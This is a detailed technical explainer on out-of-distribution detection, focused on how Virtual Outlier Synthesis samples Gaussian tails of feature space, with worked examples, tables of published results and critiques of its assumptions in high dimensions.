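# Sampling virtual outliers from low-density regions of a network's feature space

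## Out-of-distribution detection and the idea of a virtual outlier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs from outside the distribution a model was trained on, usually because they belong to a class the model never saw. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle can only choose among those ten, so it labels a photograph of a teapot as one of them, often with high probability. An OOD detector also decides whether the input is similar enough to the in-distribution (ID) data, meaning data from the training classes and source, to accept the classifier's label. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an object detector trained on street scenes that confidently assigns a moose to one of its known classes.

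Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs would help, but nobody can collect a complete set of them. A virtual outlier is an artificial substitute, a vector in the network's internal feature space that does not come from an image and that the training procedure labels as unknown. The method's sampler determines where these vectors lie. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) fits Gaussians to the features of each class and samples from their tails. Its successor, *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023), samples around training points whose nearest neighbours are far away.

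### Features, logits and energy

A classifier network transforms an input x through a series of layers. The vector that reaches the final layer is the penultimate feature, or embedding, written z here. The final layer combines z with one weight vector per class and produces one number per class, the logit fₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

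The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. A second summary of the same logits is the energy:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Large logits make the energy strongly negative, so a higher energy means a less familiar input.

Inputs with similar softmax confidences can have very different energies. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 97.6% and an energy of about −5.0. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the confidence at 97.6%, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, but moves the energy to about −10.0. In a real example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), an in-distribution image and an image from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

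Either number can serve as a detection score. The user picks a threshold, usually the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and the model gives no prediction for inputs whose scores fall on the out-of-distribution side of it.

### Confidence far from the data

Du and colleagues show the basic problem by training a three-way softmax classifier on ID points drawn from three Gaussian clusters in the plane. The classifier is overconfident in regions far from all three clusters, where there was no training data.

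A classifier can be very confident far from its training data because the training loss falls as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens at the training points, but doesn't constrain the logits elsewhere. If the logits are linear in the input, the boundaries between classes extend indefinitely, and the gap between the top two logits widens with distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. At a point five times as far from the origin along the same ray, the gap is 10 (ignoring constant terms), and the confidence exceeds 99.99%.

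Deep networks share this behaviour when they use ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, inside each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that softmax confidence tends to 1 as almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α. Beyond some value of α, αx stays in a single region, where each logit changes at a constant rate and one outgrows the rest. The theorem requires only the weak condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same mechanism in terms of the training data. The outermost piece extends indefinitely because no training points lie beyond the edge of the data to create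 further bends.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up without limit. The evidence from realistic inputs is more mixed than the toy picture suggests. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured predictions on eight datasets under various shifts and found that they usually move towards a cautious constant as inputs become less like the training data. For a classifier, that constant is roughly the frequency of each class in the training data. The features of unfamiliar inputs tend to shrink as they pass through the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determine the output. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead the model.

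Plain softmax confidence is therefore a usable detector, though far from perfect. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tried to measure how much each cause contributes to its errors, using networks trained on one of five image datasets and tested against the other four. In some cases, the OOD feature lay away from the ID features but in a region of high confidence, as in the toy example. A density model fitted to the features could detect these cases, which raised the average AUROC (a detection measure defined below) by 4.2 points. They attributed the remaining shortfall of 7.4 points to overlap, where an OOD image lands among the ID features and no score computed from those features can separate the two.

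The split is approximate because the 4.2 points also include the effect of ambiguous training images, and any misfit of the density model, a mixture of Gaussians, counts as overlap. The split still matters for virtual outliers, because points placed in empty parts of feature space directly address the first kind of error but can reduce the second only if training also changes the features. Pearce and colleagues found almost no overlap in networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and then fine-tuned on other datasets, so how much a sampler can help depends heavily on the network.

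### Measuring detection

Two measures are common in the literature. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input is scored as more familiar than a random OOD input. It is 50% for chance performance and 100% for perfect separation.

Suppose a detector scores twenty ID images and ten OOD images, with a higher score meaning more familiar:

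| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 6 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, which is 95%. It also accepts four of the ten OOD images, the ones that score 7, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the fraction of the 200 ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The ten ID images at 9 score higher than all ten OOD images (100 pairs), the nine at 6 score higher than six each (54 pairs), and the one at 2 scores higher than none. AUROC is therefore 154/200, or 77%.

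If the scores of the four OOD images fall from 7 to 5, FPR95 drops from 40% to zero, while AUROC rises to 95%. FPR95 depends on a single threshold, so a modest shift in scores can change it a lot. A large change in FPR95 alone is therefore weak evidence that a detector has become much better overall.

Both numbers also depend on the choice of OOD test data. Far-OOD data barely resemble the training classes, such as images of house numbers given to a classifier of animals. Near-OOD data resemble them closely, such as images of a new dog breed given to a classifier trained on other breeds. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) includes a near-OOD test that uses the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, as ID data.

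### Density contours from a yes-or-no classifier

These methods build on an older statistical idea, the level set. The density of ID data is high where examples are common and low where they are rare. A level set is the region where this density is above a threshold ρ, and its boundary separates familiar data from the rest. Detection requires only that boundary, not the full density, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

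Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved that an ordinary two-class classifier can find it. Choose a reference distribution that is easy to sample, such as the uniform distribution over a box. Build a training set in which a fraction s of the points are real data and the remaining 1 − s are artificial points from the reference distribution. Let r(x) be the density of the real data at x relative to the reference. The probability that a point found at x is real is then

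s·r(x) / (s·r(x) + 1 − s)

This exceeds one half exactly when r(x) is greater than (1 − s)/s. The boundary of the best possible classifier between real and artificial points is therefore the contour r(x) = ρ, where ρ = (1 − s)/s.

The proportion of artificial points sets the height of the contour. Equal numbers of artificial and real points give ρ = 1, and four artificial points for every real one give ρ = 4, which shrinks the familiar region. In their survey *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) express surprise that many inventors of outlier generators do not discuss the choice of proportion.

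People already used artificial outliers as a heuristic before the proof. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, Tax and Duin (2001) generated them uniformly in a hypersphere around the data. They used these points to tune a detector that encloses the data in a flexible boundary. The share of points inside the boundary gave an estimate of its volume, which should be small while the boundary still encloses most of the data. They also considered training a classifier directly on such points. Their warnings about this still apply: the artificial points must surround the data in every direction, and the classifier must be able to form a closed boundary and tolerate artificial points that land among real ones.

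Steinwart and colleagues cautioned that the guarantee holds for their sampling plan and that other plans may perform badly. They tested their classifier on 16 months of one computer's network traffic, summarised in twelve features per hour. It was much better at nearly all density levels than a single fitted Gaussian or a one-class support vector machine, a standard detector trained on normal data alone. A mixture of several Gaussians did about as well, so turning density estimation into classification worked in this test but had no clear advantage over a flexible model of the density itself.

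Tao and colleagues restate the argument for neural networks. They define OOD inputs as those where the ID density is below a threshold β, set so that 5% of ID data fall below it. Their ideal outlier distribution is the estimated ID density, restricted to the region below β and rescaled to integrate to 1. The rescaling makes outliers twenty times as dense as ID data throughout that region, and there are no outliers outside it. If the density estimate is right, a classifier trained on equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers should therefore place its boundary where the ID density equals β. If the estimate is wrong, the classifier learns a contour of the estimated density instead of the true one.

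Low density is only a proxy for belonging to an unknown class. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a method can recover the density level set almost perfectly and still separate a hidden class very poorly. This is an obvious risk with near-OOD inputs, since a new class that resembles the known ones may lie where the ID density is high.

### Features instead of images

The same construction could in principle use artificial images. Hein and colleagues did a version of this by training networks to give every class equal probability on noise images. These networks still made confident predictions on images very close to the noise, so the researchers added a search around each noise image for the one that produced the most confident prediction.

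High dimensionality is the main obstacle to sampling outliers uniformly. Tax and Duin compare a cube that contains the data with an outlier cube whose edges are 10% longer. In ten dimensions, the outlier cube has about 2.6 times the volume (1.1¹⁰). In the 3,072 dimensions of a 32 × 32 colour image, the ratio exceeds 10¹²⁶, and almost no uniform samples land near the data. Even after reducing images of handwritten digits to about 30 dimensions, Tax and Duin needed 100,000 artificial outliers to estimate volume reliably.

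A generative model could produce more plausible images near the edge of the data, but it also has to be trained. Du and colleagues compared VOS with a method that takes its outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images, the GAN method had an FPR95 of 37.30% with one classifier architecture and 83.71% with another. Scoring by energy, without any outliers in training, did better, at 33.01% and 27.44%. The GAN method also uses a different training loss from VOS, so these figures do not isolate the effect of working in pixels, but they show how unreliable image synthesis could be.

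Penultimate-layer features avoid both problems. The classifier already computes them, they have far fewer dimensions than the image, and a sampler can draw new ones without an image generator. However, a virtual outlier can represent only differences that the network preserves in its features. If an unfamiliar image and a familiar one produce the same feature, no point in feature space represents only the unfamiliar one.

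Outlier exposure, the main alternative, trains on real auxiliary images, which requires collecting them and removing anything that overlaps the ID classes. When Du and colleagues compared the two methods on an object detector, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 90.18%, and VOS came close at 88.70% without the extra data.

Feature space is still far too large to fill evenly. Du and colleagues' object detector uses 1,024-dimensional features, and in that many dimensions Tax and Duin's outer cube has more than 10⁴² times the volume of the inner one. VOS and NPOS therefore place their points close to the ID features, which requires a model of how those features are distributed.

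## Fitting Gaussians to features and sampling their tails

VOS models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean at its centre and a covariance matrix that describes its spread in each direction. Late in training, VOS refits these Gaussians to recent features at each step, draws 10,000 points from each one and keeps the least likely point as that class's virtual outlier.

### The Mahalanobis detector

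The Gaussians come from an older detector. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted them to the features of a classifier that had already finished training, and used them only to score test inputs. The score rests on the squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature z to class k:

D²ₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

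Here μₖ is the mean of class k and C is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of C rescales each direction by its spread, so the same displacement adds more to the distance in directions where the features vary little. The detector computes this distance for every class and uses the smallest as its score, with a higher score meaning that the input is less like the training data.

All classes share one C, and the reason lies in how a softmax classifier works. Suppose that the features of every class really were Gaussian with the same covariance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class at z. The term zᵀC⁻¹z appears in every class's density, so it cancels, and what remains is one score per class that is linear in z:

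μₖᵀC⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

where πₖ is the share of the data in class k. A softmax classifier's logits have exactly this form. If each class had its own covariance, the squared terms would not cancel and the boundaries between classes would curve.

Gaussian features imply a softmax classifier, but the converse does not hold, so Lee and colleagues conclude only that a trained classifier's features might be Gaussian. To check this, they assigned each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. With a 34-layer ResNet image network, this was as accurate as the softmax classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. That is good evidence that the Gaussians describe the boundaries between classes, but it hardly tests the Gaussians' outer tails, where VOS samples.

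The Mahalanobis distance detected OOD inputs better than softmax confidence did. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, Lee and colleagues report results equivalent to an FPR95 of 67.53% for softmax confidence and 45.49% for the distance alone. Adding a small perturbation to each input and using a weighted sum of distances from several layers together lowered the FPR95 to 3.58%.

VOS uses the same Gaussians only to generate training data. At test time, it scores an input by passing its energy through the uncertainty head, a small classifier trained to separate ID features from virtual outliers.

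### From recent features to Gaussians

Every training step changes the network's weights and therefore its features. Recomputing the features of the whole training set at each step would be far too slow, so VOS keeps a queue of recent features for each class, and new features replace the oldest. In an object detector, each labelled object supplies one feature. Du and colleagues set the queue length to 1,000 for PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They used 300 for BDD-100k, a set of driving scenes with ten classes, because some of those classes have few labelled objects.

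If the queue for class k holds Nₖ features and all the queues together hold N, the estimates are

μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ zᵢ, summing over the features in class k

C = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ (zᵢ − μₖ)(zᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ, with the inner sum over the features in class k

The second formula subtracts each feature's class mean before pooling, so the distance between two classes does not count as spread within either. When all queues have the same length, a rare class contributes as much to C as a common one.

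Pooling also helps avoid covariance matrices that can't be inverted. A covariance matrix estimated from n points around their own mean can describe spread in at most n − 1 directions. The object detector's features have 1,024 dimensions, so a separate matrix for each class, estimated from 1,000 stored features, would have zero variance in at least 25 directions and no inverse. Pooling the 20 queues raises the limit to 19,980, well above 1,024.

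Even the pooled matrix may have no inverse, for example if one feature is zero for every stored object. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on another OOD detector, reports that this happens often and that the Mahalanobis detector therefore uses a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions that have no spread. The released VOS code instead adds 0.0001 to every diagonal entry of C, a step the VOS paper doesn't mention. Each direction then has a standard deviation of at least 0.01, so virtual outliers include small random displacements even in directions where no stored feature varies. The step appears in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, a version of the CIFAR-10 code adapted for a library of OOD detection methods.

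The pytorch-ood code creates no outliers until every class's queue is full, so one rare class can delay sampling for every class. It also stores features as fixed numbers, so the training loss cannot update the network through the fitted Gaussians.

### Keeping the least likely draw

Du and colleagues define a virtual outlier for class k as a draw v from that class's Gaussian whose density falls below a small threshold ε:

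exp(−D²ₖ(v)/2) / ((2π)^(m/2) |C|^(1/2)) < ε

where m is the number of dimensions and |C| is the determinant of C, a measure of the cloud's overall volume.

A fixed ε would be hard to use. With 1,024 dimensions, the factor of 2π alone multiplies the density by about 10⁻⁴⁰⁹. The determinant also changes throughout training. If the features' spread shrank by just 1% in every direction, the density at a given Mahalanobis distance would rise nearly 30,000-fold, and a threshold that previously worked might accept no samples.

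The sampler therefore uses ranks. It draws 10,000 candidates from each class's Gaussian and sets ε at the t-th smallest density among them. Du and colleagues chose t = 1, which keeps a single candidate per class. Because all the candidates for a class come from the same Gaussian, the one with the lowest density is simply the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance. (The documentation in pytorch-ood describes the selected draws as those with the highest density, but the code itself selects the lowest.)

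A small example shows how this differs from choosing the farthest point in the ordinary sense. Take one class in two dimensions with mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and no correlation between the two. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) is then x²/4 + y². With three candidates instead of 10,000:

| Candidate | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Density |
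|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 0.0258 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 9 | 0.0009 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.25 | 0.0426 |

The sampler keeps (0, 3) because it lies three standard deviations from the mean, while (3, 0) lies only one and a half, even though both points are the same ordinary distance from the mean. The point (6, 0) would tie with (0, 3). Over many steps, the outliers form a ring around the class with the same proportions as the class, here twice as wide as it is tall.

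The ranking uses only the class's own Gaussian. If a second class had its mean at (0, 4), the sampler would still keep the outlier at (0, 3), even though it would lie one standard deviation from that mean, well inside the second class.

### The tail in many dimensions

In two dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 draws from a Gaussian is far from the mean, usually at a Mahalanobis distance of about 4.4, compared with roughly 1.4 for a typical draw. The way a computer draws from a Gaussian explains why the result is very different in 1,024 dimensions.

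The program generates a vector u of m independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, then computes the candidate v = μₖ + Lu, where L is a matrix that satisfies LLᵀ = C. C cancels when v is substituted into the distance formula, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squares of the entries of u. Which candidate is selected therefore depends only on the length of u. The mean and covariance determine where that candidate lies in feature space.

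A sum of 1,024 such squares averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of only about 45. A typical draw is thus about 32 units from the mean, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws is about 34.7 units away, less than 10% farther. Nearly all the draws lie in a thin shell, and the virtual outlier comes from its outer edge. This holds whether or not the real features are Gaussian, because the draws always come from the fitted Gaussian.

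Du and colleagues intend the outliers to lie close to the class boundary, which should help the network learn a tight boundary. As evidence, they show a two-dimensional UMAP plot of the features for the class "person", in which the outliers appear near the edge of the cluster. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plot is only a rough guide to how far out the outliers are. Their true position relative to the ID features depends on how well the Gaussian fits, and Tao and colleagues call the Gaussian model a strong and restrictive assumption.

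With 20 classes, the procedure generates 200,000 candidates at each step and keeps only 20. Over the 6,000 steps in which the PASCAL VOC detector trains with outliers, this produces about 120,000 virtual outliers. Even so many outliers may not be varied, and *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier samplers for producing outliers that lack diversity.

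### Refitting the Gaussians and starting late

The Mahalanobis detector can fit its Gaussians once because the network no longer changes. VOS fits them while the network is training, so a Gaussian fitted a few thousand steps ago would describe features that the network no longer produces. Outliers sampled from it would be in the wrong place, perhaps far from the current features or in the middle of them. The virtual outliers also contribute to the shift in features, since they enter a loss that changes the network.

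A longer queue gives more precise estimates, but its oldest features come from an earlier version of the network. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a queue of 1,000 features per class covers roughly the last fifth of a pass through the data.

Du and colleagues start using outliers two-thirds of the way through training on both detection datasets, at iteration 12,000 of 18,000 on PASCAL VOC and 60,000 of 90,000 on BDD-100k. For CIFAR-10, the instructions that Du, Wang and colleagues published with their code set the start at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

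They wait to start sampling because early features do not yet separate the classes well enough for the Gaussian estimates to be useful. While the classes overlap, the tail of one class's Gaussian can run through the middle of another, and sampling from it would teach the network to treat ordinary features as unknown. Waiting also saves computation, because the network trains without the sampler for most of the run.

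### Tests of the settings

Du and colleagues varied t, the queue length and the starting iteration one at a time on PASCAL VOC. As OOD data they used PASCAL VOC's validation images with added speckle noise, a grainy distortion that is stronger in brighter areas. This kept the real test sets out of the tuning. But a speckled photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so these tests measure how well the detector notices corrupted images of known classes. The best settings for detecting new classes could be different.

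It is not entirely clear how strictly Du and colleagues kept tuning and testing separate. Their published instructions describe the OpenImages data, one of the paper's two real OOD test sets, as the splits used for hyperparameter tuning. This conflicts with the paper's account of the speckled images, but the phrase may be left over from ProbDet, the older codebase they built on.

The clearest result is for t, the number of draws kept per class:

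| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 54.69 | 57.96 | 62.39 | 69.72 | 57.57 | 74.03 | 60.12 | 76.25 |
| AUROC (%) | 83.41 | 82.31 | 82.20 | 80.86 | 78.66 | 78.06 | 79.53 | 74.33 |

As t increases, AUROC falls fairly steadily, while FPR95 fluctuates and is slightly better at t = 5 than at t = 2. It is doubtful that less extreme outliers explain the decline, because in 1,024 dimensions the tenth most extreme draw is about 34.2 units from the mean, only 1 or 2% closer than the most extreme.

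A larger t also increases the number of outliers, from 20 per step to 200. The pytorch-ood code puts ID features and outliers into a single loss, so ten times as many outliers have ten times the weight relative to the ID features. Steinwart and colleagues' result implies that a higher proportion of artificial points shrinks the region a classifier accepts as familiar. The number of outliers is therefore at least as plausible a cause as their position. Keeping only the tenth-ranked draw would separate the two explanations, but Du and colleagues did not include that test.

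The results for queue length are less regular:

| Features per class | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 68.42 | 59.77 | 57.80 | 66.85 | 57.32 | 51.43 | 54.69 |
| AUROC (%) | 77.04 | 79.96 | 80.20 | 77.68 | 81.99 | 82.26 | 83.41 |

Du and colleagues conclude that longer queues help because they make the estimates more precise. The results for the shortest and longest queues support this. A poor result is expected with 50 features per class, because even the pooled covariance can then cover at most 980 of the 1,024 directions. But a queue of 400 did almost as badly as one of 50, and nothing about the method explains why it did worse than one of 200. The paper gives one figure per setting with no measure of variation between runs, and this dip suggests that the variation is large.

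The starting iteration has a similar pattern, with a broad improvement and some irregularity around it:

| Start | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 60.01 | 61.47 | 59.62 | 56.85 | 49.55 | 54.69 | 55.39 | 59.36 |
| AUROC (%) | 78.55 | 79.85 | 79.97 | 80.64 | 83.22 | 83.41 | 81.37 | 82.70 |

Starting early did worse even though it gave the network many more steps with outliers, which fits the explanation that early features are unsuitable. Starting at iteration 16,000 left only 2,000 steps and still reached an AUROC of 82.70%, so a short final phase may be enough. The chosen settings had the highest AUROC in all three tests, but a queue of 800 and a start at iteration 10,000 each had a lower FPR95. These settings hardly affected accuracy on known objects. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure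 of how well a detector finds and labels them, stayed between 47.2% and 49.0%.

A fourth test concerned the layer that supplies the features, and this one used real OOD images, from the photograph collection COCO. The penultimate layer is convenient because the final layer can turn a virtual outlier directly into logits. Du and colleagues compared it with the layer before it:

| Training data | Layer | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
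|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Penultimate | 47.53 | 88.70 |
| PASCAL VOC | Earlier | 50.24 | 88.24 |
| BDD-100k | Penultimate | 44.27 | 86.87 |
| BDD-100k | Earlier | 49.66 | 86.08 |

They attribute the penultimate layer's advantage to its features, which separate the classes better. The advantage is small, however. Across three runs with the penultimate layer on PASCAL VOC, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for FPR95 and 1.2 for AUROC, larger than the gap between the layers on either measure. On BDD-100k, the 5.4-point gap in FPR95 is more than twice the standard deviation of 2.0, but the 0.8-point gap in AUROC is again well within the variation between runs.

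## What the Gaussian fit assumes and where it fails

VOS treats the least likely draws from each class's Gaussian as examples of the unknown. They can serve as such examples if they lie well outside the class, the estimated covariance is accurate, points unlikely for one class are also unlikely for the others, and every class is a single Gaussian cloud of the same shape. One can test much of this by calculation, but testing the shape of the classes requires measuring real features.

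### How far out the tail lies

In m dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a draw follows the chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. The typical (root-mean-square) distance is √m, but the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.7 however large m is. The least likely of 10,000 draws therefore always lies roughly 3 units beyond a typical one, and those 3 units matter less as m grows:

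| Dimensions | Typical distance | Least likely of 10,000 draws | Ratio | Chance that a draw lies beyond twice the typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1 in 55 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 1.24 | below 1 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 1.08 | below 1 in 10³⁵⁸ |

The last row applies to the object detector. The row for 128 dimensions applies to WRN-40-2, a small image classifier common in this literature, whose feature size is given in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026). Drawing a million candidates per class instead of 10,000 would move the detector's outliers only from 34.7 to about 35.5. Two-dimensional pictures of VOS, such as the three-cluster example in Du and colleagues, are therefore misleading about how far the outliers are from the data.

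This small gap is even harder to detect from the energy. The final layer computes 20 class logits from the 1,024 coordinates, so a feature's energy depends on its displacement in at most 20 directions. Picking the longest of 10,000 random vectors favours no direction, so within those 20 directions the outlier is displaced only about 8% more than an ordinary draw. If real features followed the fitted Gaussians exactly, ID objects and virtual outliers would have almost the same distribution of energies, and the uncertainty head, which receives only the energy, would have almost nothing to learn. The outliers' average energy would even be slightly lower, because energy is the negative of log Σ exp, a convex function whose average rises with extra spread.

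VOS still improves detection in Du and colleagues' experiments, so its training signal probably comes largely from the differences between real features and the fitted Gaussians, not from the distance between the tail and the centre.

### Estimating the covariance

A 1,024-dimensional covariance matrix has more than 500,000 distinct entries. On BDD-100k, VOS estimates them from 3,000 feature vectors, stored in ten queues of 300.

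Random-matrix theory gives the size of the error. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the estimate uses N independent features. For large m and N, the Marchenko–Pastur law states that the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes, spread from (1 − √(m/N))² to (1 + √(m/N))² instead of all equaling 1. The same result holds for any covariance once each direction is measured in units of its true spread.

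| Setting | Features | Dimensions | Range of eigenvalues that should equal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 queues of 1,000 | 10,000 | 128 | 0.79 to 1.24 |
| PASCAL VOC, 20 queues of 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,024 | 0.60 to 1.50 |
| BDD-100k, 10 queues of 300 | 3,000 | 1,024 | 0.17 to 2.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, 20 queues of 50 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 0 to 4.0 |

On BDD-100k, the fitted Gaussian is thus about 1.6 times as wide as it should be in some directions and less than half as wide in others. With queues of 50, the range starts at zero because there are too few features to span every direction. The true errors are probably larger than those in the table, because features in the queues are not fully independent. Several objects can come from one photograph, and the network changes while the queues fill.

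This error harms a Mahalanobis detector more than it harms the sampler. The detector inverts the covariance matrix, so the directions with underestimated variance dominate the distance. For an ID feature left out of the estimate, the inversion multiplies the average squared distance by about N/(N − m), which is 1.5 on BDD-100k. Such a feature would have a typical distance of about 39, while the virtual outliers are at 34.7. Ordinary new objects would therefore be less likely under the fitted Gaussian than the virtual outliers. On PASCAL VOC, where the queues hold far more features, the typical distance for a new ID feature is only about 33.

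The sampler uses the matrix without inverting it, so directions that are too wide offset those that are too narrow. Measured with the true covariance, the outliers would still lie about 8% farther out than a typical ID feature. But they would extend too far in some directions and stay inside the class in others.

The low-variance directions may matter a great deal for detection. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the detector's FPR95 using only some of the principal axes. For one vision transformer, the best result came mainly from the axes with the least variance. Other models needed only a few of the highest-variance axes, and some needed nearly all the axes. A Gaussian draw spreads its displacement evenly over all the axes, relative to their variance, so it almost never produces a feature that is ten standard deviations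 out in one direction and ordinary in the other 1,023. A real unfamiliar object could produce such a feature.

### Outliers that land in another class

VOS selects an outlier because it is unlikely for the class that generated it, without checking the other classes. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, tested a remedy. Their variant, VOS with cross-class rejection, computes each outlier's likelihood under every class's Gaussian and discards it if any other class gives a higher value than the class that generated it. They trained both versions on PASCAL VOC:

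| Method | FPR95 (%), COCO | FPR95 (%), OpenImages | AUROC (%), COCO | AUROC (%), OpenImages | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.22 | 52.74 | 89.04 | 85.97 | 2.43 |
| VOS with cross-class rejection | 45.59 | 47.96 | 89.40 | 87.19 | 7.38 |

Rejection improves every detection figure, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With the same network architecture, Du and colleagues reported an FPR95 for ordinary VOS of 47.77% on COCO and 48.33% on OpenImages, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.6 points over three runs. Against those figures, rejection lowers FPR95 by about two points on COCO and by almost nothing on OpenImages. Most of the OpenImages gain in the table arises because its result for ordinary VOS is worse than the one in the original paper.

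The geometry also suggests that the problem should be rare when classes are well separated. Because all classes share one covariance, another class is more likely at a point exactly when its mean is closer in Mahalanobis distance. If two class means are 4 units apart in this distance, about 35% of virtual outliers from one class would lie closer to the other's mean in two dimensions. The share falls to about 5% in 128 dimensions and about 3% in 1,024, because the outlier's displacement is spread over so many directions that little of it points towards the other class. For ordinary draws, the share is 2.3% in any number of dimensions. In high dimensions, the rejection test therefore discards outliers only slightly more often than a nearest-mean classifier would mislabel ordinary features. The test matters most for pairs of classes that the detector already confuses.

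The tripled training time looks avoidable. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to computing likelihoods under each Gaussian in turn, but with a shared covariance, one linear score per class is enough to compare the likelihoods.

An outlier can pass the test even if it lies where familiar objects are common. When two classes are close together, a point just on its own class's side of the midpoint between them still passes. Karzanov and Detyniecki plotted VOS outliers with UMAP and found some in the regions between classes, where the ordinary classification boundary lies. Raising the energy there affects objects that are ambiguous between two known classes, which is a different problem from recognising unknown ones.

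Real OOD features also differ from VOS outliers in their pattern of distances to the class means. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) sorted each image's squared Mahalanobis distances to all the class means, using classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and features scaled to length one. ID images were close to one mean and far from the rest, while OOD images were fairly far from all of them, with a less distinct minimum. A VOS outlier keeps the ID pattern because it is sampled around one class mean and lies only slightly farther out than that class's own features. Cross-class rejection, which removes outliers that fall too close to another class, reinforces that pattern.

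### Whether classes form Gaussian clouds

In many standard networks, the penultimate features come from a ReLU, sometimes followed by averaging, so they cannot be negative, but a Gaussian fitted to them can produce negative values. If a coordinate's mean equals its standard deviation, about 16% of Gaussian draws will be negative. With 1,024 such coordinates, a typical draw has about 160 negative values. Even if every mean were three standard deviations above zero and the coordinates were independent, about three draws in four would contain at least one negative value. The final layer still computes an energy for these vectors, so the training loss can act on points that no image could produce.

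Formal tests of normality can rule out an exact Gaussian, but they give little idea of how bad the approximation is for a sampler. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to the true-class logits of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The test rejected normality for all ten digits, although its statistic, which is 1 for a perfect fit, ranged from 0.983 to 0.998. A second test, on all ten logits jointly, also rejected normality. With thousands of images per digit, such tests can detect departures too small to matter. A logit is also a weighted sum of many features, and such sums tend to be closer to Gaussian than the features themselves.

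The lengths, or norms, of feature vectors provide better evidence. In many dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian feature vector should stay close to the squared length of the class mean plus the total variance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked this on SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier with 1,024-dimensional features. Simulated features drawn from the fitted Gaussians varied little in length within each class. The lengths of the real features varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were much more common than under a Gaussian. Plots of the features along individual directions also showed heavy tails.

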